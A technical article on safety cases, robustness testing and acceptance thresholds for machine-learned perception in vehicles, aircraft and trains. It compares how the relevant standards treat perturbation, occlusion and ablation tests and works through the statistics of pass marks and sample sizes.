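The researchers translated these sentences into logical formulas and tried to derive the conclusion with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. The conclusion doesn't follow from these sentences alone. Somebody also has to establish that the hand-drawn boxes cover the pedestrians, because if an annotator cut off an outstretched arm, the enlarged box may cut it off too. The proof succeeded once the researchers added this premise and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

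If an engineer had full confidence in the first two statements, Dempster's rule could lead them to assign 100% confidence to the conclusion, even though the premise about the labels was missing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a number is at most an upper bound. It limits the confidence the argument can justify, but the conclusion might still be true for other reasons, for instance because the enlarged boxes are larger than necessary.

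The proof relies on a very strong reading of "faithfully represent", in which any behaviour that the network shows on all training images must also occur on all images in the domain. The researchers chose this condition for simplicity, and no real data set satisfies it. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the car is safe, but it does list everything that someone would have to establish to show this.

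There is a similar gap when an argument uses test results on masked legs to draw a conclusion about legs hidden behind parked cars. The argument assumes that real cars impair detection no more than masks do. If the engineers are only 30% confident in this assumption, being 99% sure of the test result and of the sample adds little support for the conclusion.

### Sensitivity analysis of the argument

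Engineers can also analyse how sensitive the safety argument itself is by changing the confidence in one piece of evidence and calculating how much the confidence in the top claim changes. This shows where more work would be worthwhile. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) explains the calculation and extends it.

They distinguish the confidence $x_i$ that a piece of evidence is correct from the strength $v_i$ with which it would support the claim if it were. If each piece can support the claim on its own, they combine them with a "noisy OR":

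$$P(\text{claim})=1-(1-k)\prod_i\,(1-x_i v_i)$$

Here $k$ is any confidence in the claim that doesn't depend on the listed evidence. In their example, an algorithm has passed its tests and has a formal proof of correctness. The engineers are 90% confident in the test results, but give the tests a strength of only 17% because no finite number of tests can cover every case. The proof would establish the claim conclusively if it were correct, but nobody has checked it yet, so the engineers are 50% confident in it.

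With $k=0$, confidence in the claim is $1-(1-0.153)(1-0.5)\approx 0.58$. Raising confidence in the test results to 100% increases this only to 0.59. A review that raises confidence in the proof to 90% increases it to 0.92, so the engineers should review the proof.

If a claim needs all its sub-claims to hold, a "noisy AND" combines the confidence in each. For two sub-claims with full strength and no leakage, it multiplies the two confidences. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a detector copes with haze and 60% confident that it copes with people whose legs are hidden. Their confidence in both together is 54%. Removing all doubt about haze would raise this to 60%, while increasing confidence about hidden legs to 90% would raise it to 81%. Another perturbation test of haze would therefore add less to the combined confidence than a good collection of photographs of partly hidden people.

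Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to give consistent confidence values, and that software turns rough guesses into spuriously exact results such as 73.3662625%. They therefore treat the values as starting points and compare ratios instead of absolute numbers. This helps only partly, because the ratios still depend on the starting values. In the example with the proof, discarding the proof lowers confidence in the claim by 73%. If the tests had a strength of 50% instead of 17%, discarding it would lower confidence by 38%. The proof is the more important evidence in both cases, so the ranking of the evidence may be more reliable than the size of the effect.

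The main addition by Hobbs and colleagues is a way to find doubts that affect several branches of an argument at once. The idea came from a real safety case. After its release, the engineers learned that one piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that had used it. A tree diagram doesn't show such connections, so the researchers label each piece of evidence with its author, approver, equipment and dates, and use a program to search for suspicious patterns.

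A test of this method used a safety case for a train control system with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. The program detected that a reviewer, called Jane Green in the example, had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after its submission. It then reduced the confidence in everything else she had approved, including almost all the verification reports. Confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%. A fast approval doesn't prove that the review was careless, but a second person can easily check some of the reports.

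For sensitivity analyses, the labels should also include the test images, the masking software and the version of the network. A heatmap, a deletion test and a feature-map analysis may appear in different branches of the argument but use the same grey fill. If that fill disrupts the network, all three become weaker evidence. After an update to the detector, a search for results with the old version number would show how much of the safety case no longer has valid evidence.

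## What the safety standards ask for

The main safety standards for road vehicles, aircraft and trains do not require occlusion tests or set pass marks for them. Several require evidence that a function still works when its inputs are disturbed, but let the developer choose the disturbances and the limits. None of the standards requires unit ablation either, although ISO 26262 recommends fault injection, a related technique.

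In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex labelled "informative" contains explanation but no requirements. Standards are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract makes them binding. ISO writes standards but does not assess products.

### Faults: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S), exposure (E, how often the situation occurs) and controllability (C, how hard it is for people to avoid the harm). Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the table that turns these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). When all three ratings are at least 1, the table amounts to adding them up:

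| S + E + C | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D (strictest) |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM: ordinary quality management is enough |

If a fault stops a driverless car from detecting pedestrians in town, engineers might rate the event S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. With an attentive driver, controllability might be C1, which gives ASIL B. Abbaspour and colleagues expect some systems to move to higher ASILs as drivers become less able to help.

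ISO 26262 has tables of recommended methods for each level. At ASIL D, it highly recommends fault injection when testing software units. It also recommends measuring structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network because a single image passes through every layer and can bring coverage close to 100%.

The hardware metrics are a better fit. The single-point fault metric is, in simplified form,

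$$\text{SPFM}=1-\frac{\lambda_{\text{dangerous}}}{\lambda_{\text{all}}}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ is the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware, and $\lambda_{\text{dangerous}}$ is the rate of those that can lead directly to the hazard without a safety mechanism catching them. The target is at least 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D. There is also a metric for faults that stay hidden until a second one occurs, and a limit on the overall rate of dangerous hardware failures, which at ASIL D is 10⁻⁸ per hour.

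Suppose a chip has 500 faults per billion hours, and fault injection shows that 4% of them would make the detector miss pedestrians for long enough to matter. That is 20 dangerous faults per billion hours, so the metric is 96%, too low even for ASIL C. If duplicated feature maps catch 90% of these faults, 2 remain and the metric rises to 99.6%. The calculation needs results from fault injection because an ablation ranking mostly measures damage unlike what hardware faults cause.

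ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, so it mostly does not apply to perturbation and occlusion tests that simulate conditions such as fog or parked cars blocking the view. It would apply to a test that simulates noisy images from a defective camera. For ASIL C and D, the standard requires the person who assesses functional safety to come from outside the development team.

### Limits of a working function: ISO 21448

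A detector can miss a pedestrian in fog even when all its hardware and code work as intended. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such cases. Engineers applying it look for functional insufficiencies, such as a network's inability to recognise people when only their upper bodies are visible, and for the triggering conditions that expose these insufficiencies, such as a parked car hiding people's legs.

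A function can be uncritical under ISO 26262 and still need analysis under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The system misidentifies a similar-looking road beside the motorway as the motorway and offers hands-off driving there. The ratings are S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so the function is rated QM, or uncritical, under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk is too high in order to illustrate the procedure, so their example does not establish how large the risk is.

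They then derive requirements for the component that recognises the road. One is in effect a perturbation test, which requires accuracy to fall by less than 1% when the GPS position is off by up to 5 metres, the camera has moderate noise, or there is light to moderate rain or fog. A tester would still have to define "moderate". Another requires 99% of classifications to be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. The component has to update its confidence at least five times a second, or at least 180,000 times in ten hours. If each update counts as a classification, 99% accuracy over 180,000 updates would allow 1,800 errors, although the hourly limit allows only one.

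ISO 21448 does not require any of the three sensitivity analyses. Perturbation tests are a natural way to examine known triggering conditions, and the standard mentions noise injection among its possible verification methods. An occlusion heatmap can suggest a condition nobody had thought of, such as a branch across the top of a sign. Developers also need evidence from driving and simulation that unidentified hazardous situations are rare enough. The standard uses acceptance criteria and validation targets for this. The manufacturer evaluates the remaining risk before deciding whether to release the system.

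### ISO/PAS 8800 and the project's own argument

Neither standard was written mainly for learned components. In December 2024 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, known as ISO/PAS 8800. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full international standard and can appear sooner. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. It applies to any AI method and any vehicle function with safety requirements, including an engine controller, which ISO 21448 would not cover.

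In the introduction to the specification, ISO states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. ISO's reasons are that the applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for each project to use in writing its own assurance argument.

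Clause 8 covers that argument, with separate parts on the argument's context, on categories of evidence and on how to evaluate the result. The later clauses cover the work that produces the evidence: deriving requirements, choosing an architecture, managing data, verification and validation, safety analysis, monitoring in operation, and checking the software tools. A perturbation test would belong mainly to verification. A heatmap or an ablation study fits better under safety analysis, where engineers look for the causes of errors.

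Clause 8 also covers "quantitative targets and qualitative arguments" under one heading, which fits the introduction. If ISO can't state in general which product characteristics make a detector safe enough, a developer who sets a recall target of 95% has to argue why 95% is sufficient for the particular vehicle.

ISO's August 2024 draft covers heatmaps in an informative annex, which has headings on "attention or saliency maps", on verifying feature selection and on interpretable latent features, meaning internal activations that people can make sense of. It lists all three as safety measures for training. An occlusion heatmap is a kind of saliency map, so a developer can cite the annex to support using one, but the annex does not require it. No heading concerns unit ablation. Another annex gives examples of assurance claim points for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. A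 confidence argument about grey patches would attach to the one for evidence.

### A stop sign detector, step by step

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins (2025) takes a traffic sign detector through one round of the process as a worked example. He leaves out hardware faults, so the example contains no fault injection or unit ablation.

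The analysis of the whole vehicle produces three safety requirements. The detector must find stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres, it must rarely report a sign that isn't there, and it must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Hawkins turns these into two requirements that a developer can test directly. Mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision, recall and the accuracy of the boxes, must be at least 0.90 for stop signs. It must also stay at 0.90 under the following conditions:

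| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign obscured | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

The list includes obscured signs only as a condition the detector must handle. Sliding a grey patch across a sign would at most help find which 10% of it matters most.

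ISO/PAS 8800 calls the documents and other results of each phase "work products", and sensitivity results could appear in several of them. The middle column comes from Hawkins's example, except the entry for known insufficiencies, which applies his suggestion about fog. The right-hand column adds possible results.

| Work product | Stop sign example | Possible sensitivity result |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety requirements | mAP of at least 0.90 under the listed conditions | The disturbances to test and their limits |
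| Known insufficiencies | Fog beyond a certain level | Detection fails when the top edge of the sign is covered |
| Dataset requirements | Images for every viable combination of conditions | A heatmap as the reason for collecting signs behind branches |
| Development process, with its log | Why the developers chose this model | How the candidate networks compare under noise |
| Verification report | mAP against the strength of artificial haze | The full curve, with the pass mark |
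| Validation report | Whether the requirements hold in the complete system | Missed signs in real fog, compared with the artificial kind |

Negative results are useful for the row on known insufficiencies. The specification requires developers to tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle about the conditions in which the network doesn't meet its requirements. If the detector fails in haze, those engineers might restrict the car to lighter fog. The specification also requires pass and fail criteria for every test case of an AI component, so a heatmap without a threshold isn't a complete test case, though it can still inform the safety analysis.

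The haze test works like the fog test in AMLAS and uses DeepCert. The selected network keeps its mAP of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins says the developer must show that the network is no worse at spotting stop signs in fog than a competent driver. The haze result supports this claim only if someone has measured how well drivers do at a setting of 0.5. It also isn't clear whether 0.5 corresponds to "high" fog in the list of conditions. If high fog corresponds to 0.7, the network fails the robustness requirement. DeepCert's formal proofs were designed for image classifiers, so extending them to an object detector would need further work.

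The pass mark of 0.90 also needs more support. Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs, places every box perfectly and never raises a false alarm. Its average precision is about 0.90, so it passes, but it misses 10% of the signs, while the safety requirement allows misses in 5% of frames. Hawkins does say developers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, so in this case they would have to raise it or test recall separately.

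The data requirement is also hard to meet. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind, and a fifth of these are set aside for internal tests. Some combinations may be impossible, but many of the rest will lack a real photograph. Hawkins fills gaps by adding fog mathematically and rain and glare with generative AI, and people check random samples of the AI-generated images. A test on such images needs the same argument about realism as any other perturbation test.

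### UL 4600 and the general AI standards

UL 4600 is an American standard, first published in 2020, for autonomous products that operate without a human driver in charge. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it relies on a safety case, but it has much longer lists of topics for developers to address, graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Developers can leave out some of the lower-graded topics if they document a reason. They have to explain why their evidence about the learned component is good enough, and any of the three sensitivity analyses could be part of that explanation. The standard does not set pass marks for a detector or prescribe which test to use.

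UL 4600 requires an independent assessor to examine the safety case. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to show whether a claim still holds. For a claim that the detector finds people behind parked cars, one indicator might be how often the car first detects such a person too late to brake gently. A rise in this rate would count against the claim and any occlusion test used to support it.

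The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods and distinguishes four properties:

- Stability: the output stays the same, or nearly so, when the input changes within a given range.
- Sensitivity: how much the output varies when the input changes.
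- Relevance: how much each part of the input contributes to the output.
- Reachability: whether the network can reach a particular output or state from a given set of inputs.

Perturbation tests are closest to the first two, and occlusion tests are closest to relevance. The series is about how a network responds to its inputs, so it doesn't cover removing units from the network. It also doesn't specify how robust a pedestrian detector must be, so a developer who cites it still needs another source for that limit. ISO/PAS 8800 mentions Part 1 as additional guidance.

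ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, contains guidance but no requirements, and nobody certifies products against it. It sorts AI technology into classes according to how well existing safety standards apply. Those standards are sufficient for Class I, and ISO notes that ISO 26262 would be enough for Class I technology in a car. A pedestrian detector would more likely fall into Class II, for which developers need additional methods. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's ideas on safety properties and on virtual and physical testing to road vehicles, but doesn't use its classes. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to add requirements.

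### Aviation: stability, robustness and a late standard

In aviation, an authority approves the product before it flies. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out what it expects of learned systems in a concept paper. The second issue appeared in 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and its objectives are worded with "should".

The paper treats stability and robustness separately. A trained model is stable if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output:

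$$\lVert x'-x\rVert<\delta\;\Rightarrow\;\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert<\varepsilon$$

For a network that locates a runway, $\delta$ might be a change of one brightness step in every pixel, and $\varepsilon$ a shift of two pixels in the position of a corner. The applicant should verify this across the whole operational design domain. Since nobody can test every image, they need a sampling plan, a proof for limited regions, or both.

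The paper also covers the stability of the learning algorithm, which an engineer tests by slightly changing the training data, retraining and comparing the resulting models. The three sensitivity analyses do not test this because they all examine a network that has already been trained. A stable algorithm would make it easier to argue that evidence still applies after an update, although the developer would still have to repeat the tests.

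Robustness concerns adverse conditions, which for a camera system include fog and snow at the edge of the domain, inputs outside the training distribution, and adversarial changes. The applicant should check both properties first on the trained model and again on the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, because converting the model can change the results. Perturbation tests are therefore almost a standard expectation in European aviation. Occlusion heatmaps could support EASA's separate objectives on explainability, but no objective specifically covers unit ablation.

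These objectives are guidance, not yet detailed rules. EASA published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

The industry's own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, is writing it with SAE International in the United States. The target was the end of 2025 in an older version of EUROCAE's page *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, and June 2026 in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August 2025 presentation to a meeting of the US aviation authority. Both dates have passed, and EUROCAE now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and example applications due in June 2027. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, which may explain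 part of the delay. A developer can work from the draft but can't yet claim compliance with a published standard.

The seventh draft, as SAE International and EUROCAE describe it, covers only supervised learning in models that do not change in operation. Aviation rates software and hardware from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no safety effect, and the draft excludes levels A and B. It might cover a runway detector that gives the crew additional information, but not one that an aircraft relies on to land itself in fog.

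The draft treats safety in machine learning as meeting set performance thresholds, with some errors accepted. It also treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or neither. A detector that finds 95% of runways could therefore count as correct if the requirement is 95%, and the rest of the aircraft has to handle the 5% it misses. Sensitivity results would help show whether those misses are scattered or all occur in one condition, such as low sun.

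### Rail

The European standard EN 50129 requires electronic railway signalling systems to have a safety case, which independent assessors examine. There is less guidance for learned perception. EN 50128, the older software standard, advised against using AI to correct faults at its higher safety levels, but that entry doesn't cover recognising obstacles on a track or testing an obstacle detector for a driverless train.

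These standards do not require any of the three sensitivity analyses. A developer who used a perturbation test would have to present it in the safety case as evidence for a particular claim, for example that the train detects a person on the track in heavy rain. A train may need several hundred metres to stop, much farther than a road vehicle, so the person may be only a few pixels tall when the detector has to recognise them.

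### The standards side by side

| Standard | Perturbation tests | Occlusion tests | Unit ablation | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Relevant only to disturbances caused by faults | No specific requirement | Recommends fault injection, not ablation | Independent assessor at ASIL C and D |
| ISO 21448 | Optional method for known triggering conditions | Optional aid for finding triggering conditions | No specific requirement | Manufacturer, when deciding on release |
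| ISO/PAS 8800 | Needed in practice to verify a robustness requirement | Saliency maps in an informative annex | Not in any heading | Whoever evaluates the project's assurance argument |
| UL 4600 | Possible evidence | Possible evidence | Possible evidence | Independent assessor |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Main subject | Related to the property of relevance | Outside its subject | Nobody by default |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | General guidance | General guidance | No specific guidance | Nobody by default |
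| EASA concept paper | Recommended through its stability and robustness objectives | Possible support for explainability | No objective of its own | EASA |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Not final | Not final | Not final | Aviation authority |
| Rail standards | Possible evidence | Possible evidence | Possible evidence | Independent assessor |

### Should a standard prescribe the test?

The history of occlusion tests supports ISO's decision not to prescribe methods. A committee writing in 2015 might well have required Zeiler and Fergus's grey-square test, which was then the obvious choice. In 2022, Jain and colleagues showed that blacking out parts of an image can give badly misleading results. ISO 26262 went seven years between its first and second editions, so a flawed test could have remained compulsory for years.

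Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), of the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs, defend the project-specific argument in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*. They point out that traditional standards are built around implementing specified requirements correctly, whereas confidence in a learned model depends heavily on testing. They recommend ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim solution for aerospace, rail and nuclear technology because little of its content is specific to cars.

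That recommendation works for the structure of an argument but less well for its evidence. A rail company could adopt the clauses on data and verification almost unchanged, but it could not reuse a haze setting or a stopping distance from a car.

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, criticized safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), warning that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved already assumed the Nimrod was safe.

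A developer of a pedestrian detector can make the same mistake when choosing the patch size, the fill and the threshold for an occlusion test. A prescribed test would remove these choices and let authorities compare products. But developers would train their networks on the prescribed haze, and a good result would then be weaker evidence about other kinds of haze.

Frequent updates make it harder to choose between fixed tests and a safety argument. Joyce and colleagues expect new versions of models every few months or even weeks, whereas conventional software used to change over years. Fixed tests can run automatically after each update, while people have to reconsider an argument. But an update may introduce a new kind of network for which the tests don't work.

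Much of the disagreement depends on how mature a method is. Fault injection has a clear physical meaning, so a standard can reasonably recommend it and set numerical targets for hardware. Researchers still disagree about how to fill an occluded region, so it is too early to require a specific procedure for occlusion tests. A standard could still require developers to report the patch size, the fill, a control patch and every version of the test they ran. This would leave them free to choose a method while making it harder to hide a bad result.

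Aviation already separates what an applicant must show from how to show it. An authority sets an objective and publishes acceptable means of compliance, which applicants may follow or replace with an equivalent method of their own. Learned systems still lack many such means, and EASA supervised a two-year research project, MLEAP, to identify concrete ones. If one of them turned out to rely on unrealistic haze, EASA could replace it without changing the robustness objective.

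## Setting and justifying acceptance thresholds

Because the standards leave the limits of a test to the developer, a safety case has to contain both the pass mark and the reasons for it. A pass mark such as "recall must not fall by more than five percentage points in moderate haze" looks like one number, but it needs three:

- the disturbance limit, which is the strongest disturbance the detector has to withstand, for example haze with an opacity of 0.5
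- the allowed loss, here five points of recall
- the confidence level, which is how sure the engineer has to be that the true loss, and not just the loss on the test images, stays within the limit

The confidence level can decide whether a detector passes. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 unrelated pedestrians with and without haze. The detector finds 60 of them only in the clear images and 20 only in the hazy ones, so recall falls by four points. The standard error is about 0.9 points, which puts the upper 95% limit at 5.5 points. The detector doesn't pass, although the measured loss is below five points. With 4,000 pedestrians and the same proportions, the upper limit would be 4.7 points and the detector would pass.

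Developers can justify these numbers in four ways.

| Basis | What it can set | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable system risk | Allowed loss | Depends on frequencies and independence assumptions that are hard to check |
| Human vision | Disturbance limit | Shows what people can recognise, not what is safe |
| Earlier model | Allowed loss | Makes the earlier model's faults acceptable |
| Expert judgement | All three | Hard to check, and experts may copy numbers from other projects |

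### The acceptance rule in ISO 21448

The most direct justification starts from the harm that society will tolerate. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the acceptance rule from an annex of ISO 21448. A developer may accept the system if

$$E[H] < A_H \quad\text{with confidence } 1-\alpha$$

Here $E[H]$ is the expected harm per kilometre or per hour, $A_H$ is the acceptance criterion, and $\alpha$ is the largest tolerable probability that a system that violates the criterion passes by chance.

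ISO's example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. It must not do so more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, a rate that engineers can calculate from traffic statistics. If the unwanted braking events occur independently and at a constant rate, and the test drive contains none of them, the required distance is

$$\tau=\frac{-\ln\alpha}{A_H}$$

With an invented criterion of one event per million kilometres and 95% confidence, this gives 3.0 million kilometres.

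That is stricter than necessary, because most unwanted braking doesn't end in a collision. ISO 21448 therefore allows developers to convert the criterion for harm into one for the hazardous behaviour:

$$R_{HB}=\frac{A_H}{P(S\mid C)\,P(C\mid E)\,P(E\mid HB)}$$

$P(E\mid HB)$ is the probability that somebody is exposed when the car brakes, $P(C\mid E)$ is the probability that they cannot control the situation, and $P(S\mid C)$ is the probability that the harm is then severe enough to count. If another car follows closely in 10% of cases, its driver cannot stop in time in 20% of those, and every collision is severe enough to count, the system is allowed to brake without reason at most once per 20,000 kilometres. The test distance shrinks to 60,000 kilometres. That distance would double if following drivers failed to stop in 40% of cases instead of 20%, so these probabilities need as much evidence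 as the test drive.

ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues put the level in the standard's example at 67% and calculate that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. By the formula, a factor of 4.6 corresponds to a starting level of 63%, while the factor from 67% would be about 4.2. Both levels are low, since even at 63% a system exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of passing.

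### From an aircraft hazard to a miss rate per image

The distance driven without unwanted braking is a target for the whole vehicle, but the developer of a detector needs a limit on recall or missed detections. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such a limit for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards an area they must not enter. A neural network detects the "No Entry" signs that mark these areas in camera images.

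1. The hazard is a missing warning. Pilots look out for the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates the failure as minor, with a tolerable probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree divides this budget among the parts of the system. Missed signs receive 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. With an average of two signs per flight, that leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation.
3. The system must detect a sign within 85 metres. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the pilot's three-second reaction and the braking use up about 66 metres. The remaining 19 metres last 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at ten per second.
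4. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{sign not confirmed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The probability of failure equals the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when the miss rate $p$ is about 0.124. Pai rounds $p$ down to 0.1, where the probability of failure is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The safety requirement thus becomes a recall of at least 90% per image. Pai calculates that a developer would need at least 26,393 independent test images to measure the miss rate to within 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with an error probability of 0.001.

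An assessor can dispute each step of this derivation separately, which is its main strength. The derivation also shows how much the statistical model matters. An earlier assessment of the same braking system by Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five detections. By the binomial formula, a network with that miss rate would fail to confirm about four signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

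The binomial model assumes that errors on successive images are independent, but these images show nearly the same scene. Pai accepts that the model can therefore set requirements but not verify them, yet considers the requirements valid because they meet the safety objective by construction. This is too generous for the 90% recall requirement, which a network can meet while exceeding the limit on unconfirmed signs. Suppose that, for one sign in a hundred, low sun makes the network miss the sign in 90% of images, and that it misses the other signs in 9.2% of images. The average miss rate is 10%, as required, but the system fails to confirm about 1% of all signs, 50 times the limit.

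To test the limit for whole signs directly with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. A perturbation test with low sun would find this weakness with far fewer images. It wouldn't replace the large test, since other conditions could cause the same problem.

Pai leaves disturbances to future work and suggests dividing the permitted error into one share for poor robustness and another for ordinary failures to generalise. A robustness share of 0.01 would permit the low-sun failures, because they add only 0.009 to the average. The division would need a separate limit for each condition, set for whole signs.

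### How many encounters without a miss?

A simpler claim for the pedestrian detector is that it misses fewer than 1% of encounters, where an encounter is one approach to one pedestrian. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the detector would get through $n$ independent encounters without a miss with probability $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% at $n=299$. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, give the general form for a limit $p$ and an error probability $\alpha$:

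$$n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A test that allows for a miss must be larger. The last two columns show how likely a good detector is to pass.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for 95% confidence | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

All three tests protect equally well against accepting a bad detector, but the smallest is the most likely to reject a good one. A detector that misses one encounter in 200, half the permitted rate, would fail the 299-encounter test almost four times out of five. A developer who expects a miss rate close to the limit should therefore plan a long test. A developer who can only run a short test needs a detector far better than required to have a good chance of passing.

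As with any test set, the encounters must also match the mix of conditions on the road.

### Ten frames of the same pedestrian

Video makes it tempting to count frames instead of encounters, although successive frames are nearly alike. For $m$ frames per encounter and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results within an encounter, the effective sample size is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

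With ten frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1. The 2,990 frames in a recording of 299 encounters are therefore equivalent to only about 329 independent frames.

An engineer who counts each frame as a separate encounter makes a serious error. If 30 encounters provide 300 frames with no misses, that appears just enough to show a miss rate below 1%. But frames from the same encounter are correlated, so these 300 are equivalent to only 33 independent frames, which show only that the rate is below about 9%.

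Even at a lower correlation of 0.5, the divisor would be 5.5. Engineers can estimate the correlation from their own recordings, but the estimate will be poor if they have few misses. Counting encounters rather than frames is safer. It also suits the claim better, because tracking software can bridge a missed frame but not a missed encounter. Encounters can also be correlated. Patel and Jung point out that scenes cut from one continuous drive share the vehicle, the day and the weather.

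### What people can still recognise

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes human vision as the standard for how much haze a detector has to withstand, which risk calculations and sample sizes don't determine. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

They tested this with about 2,000 people recruited online, who saw each photograph for 0.2 seconds and decided whether it showed a car. They used 1,000 pairs of original and disturbed images for each of eight disturbances, including frost, blur and noise, and collected five answers per image.

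The same setting can ruin one photograph and barely change another, so Hu and colleagues measure the visible change in each image instead of the setting:

$$\Delta_v = 1-\text{VIF}(x,x')$$

Visual information fidelity estimates how much of the visual information in the original image $x$ survives in the disturbed image $x'$. The visual change calculated from it is 0 if people cannot see the disturbance or if it improves the picture, and close to 1 if little information survives. The researchers sorted the images by visual change and looked for the level at which people's accuracy fell significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. The resulting requirement is that a network's average accuracy on frosted images with a visual change of up to 0.84 must be no lower than on the originals.

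A second limit, on consistency, is that frost with a visible change of up to 0.91 should not make the network change its answers more often than barely visible frost does. A developer could test this on unlabelled recordings from the road, although a network that is consistently wrong would pass.

The method turns a vague expectation into a test that anyone can repeat. It could supply the measurement missing from the stop sign example written for BSI, in which the developer must show that the detector copes with fog as well as a competent driver. But the limits apply only to the images and the task used in the experiment. Here are the accuracy limits for the four disturbances that Hu and colleagues tried on both ImageNet photographs and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures:

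| Disturbance | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.8 instead of 0.87.) Hu and colleagues say that engineers can reuse a limit for new images from the same source. They checked this by recalculating the curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no meaningful difference from the full set. This check is weak because the full set contains both subsets. A developer of a pedestrian detector would have to repeat the experiment with street scenes from a similar camera.

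The limit also depends on the number of participants. In a small experiment, even a considerable drop in human accuracy may not be statistically significant, which makes the tolerated range too wide. With more participants, smaller drops become significant and the requirement gets stricter, although human vision hasn't changed.

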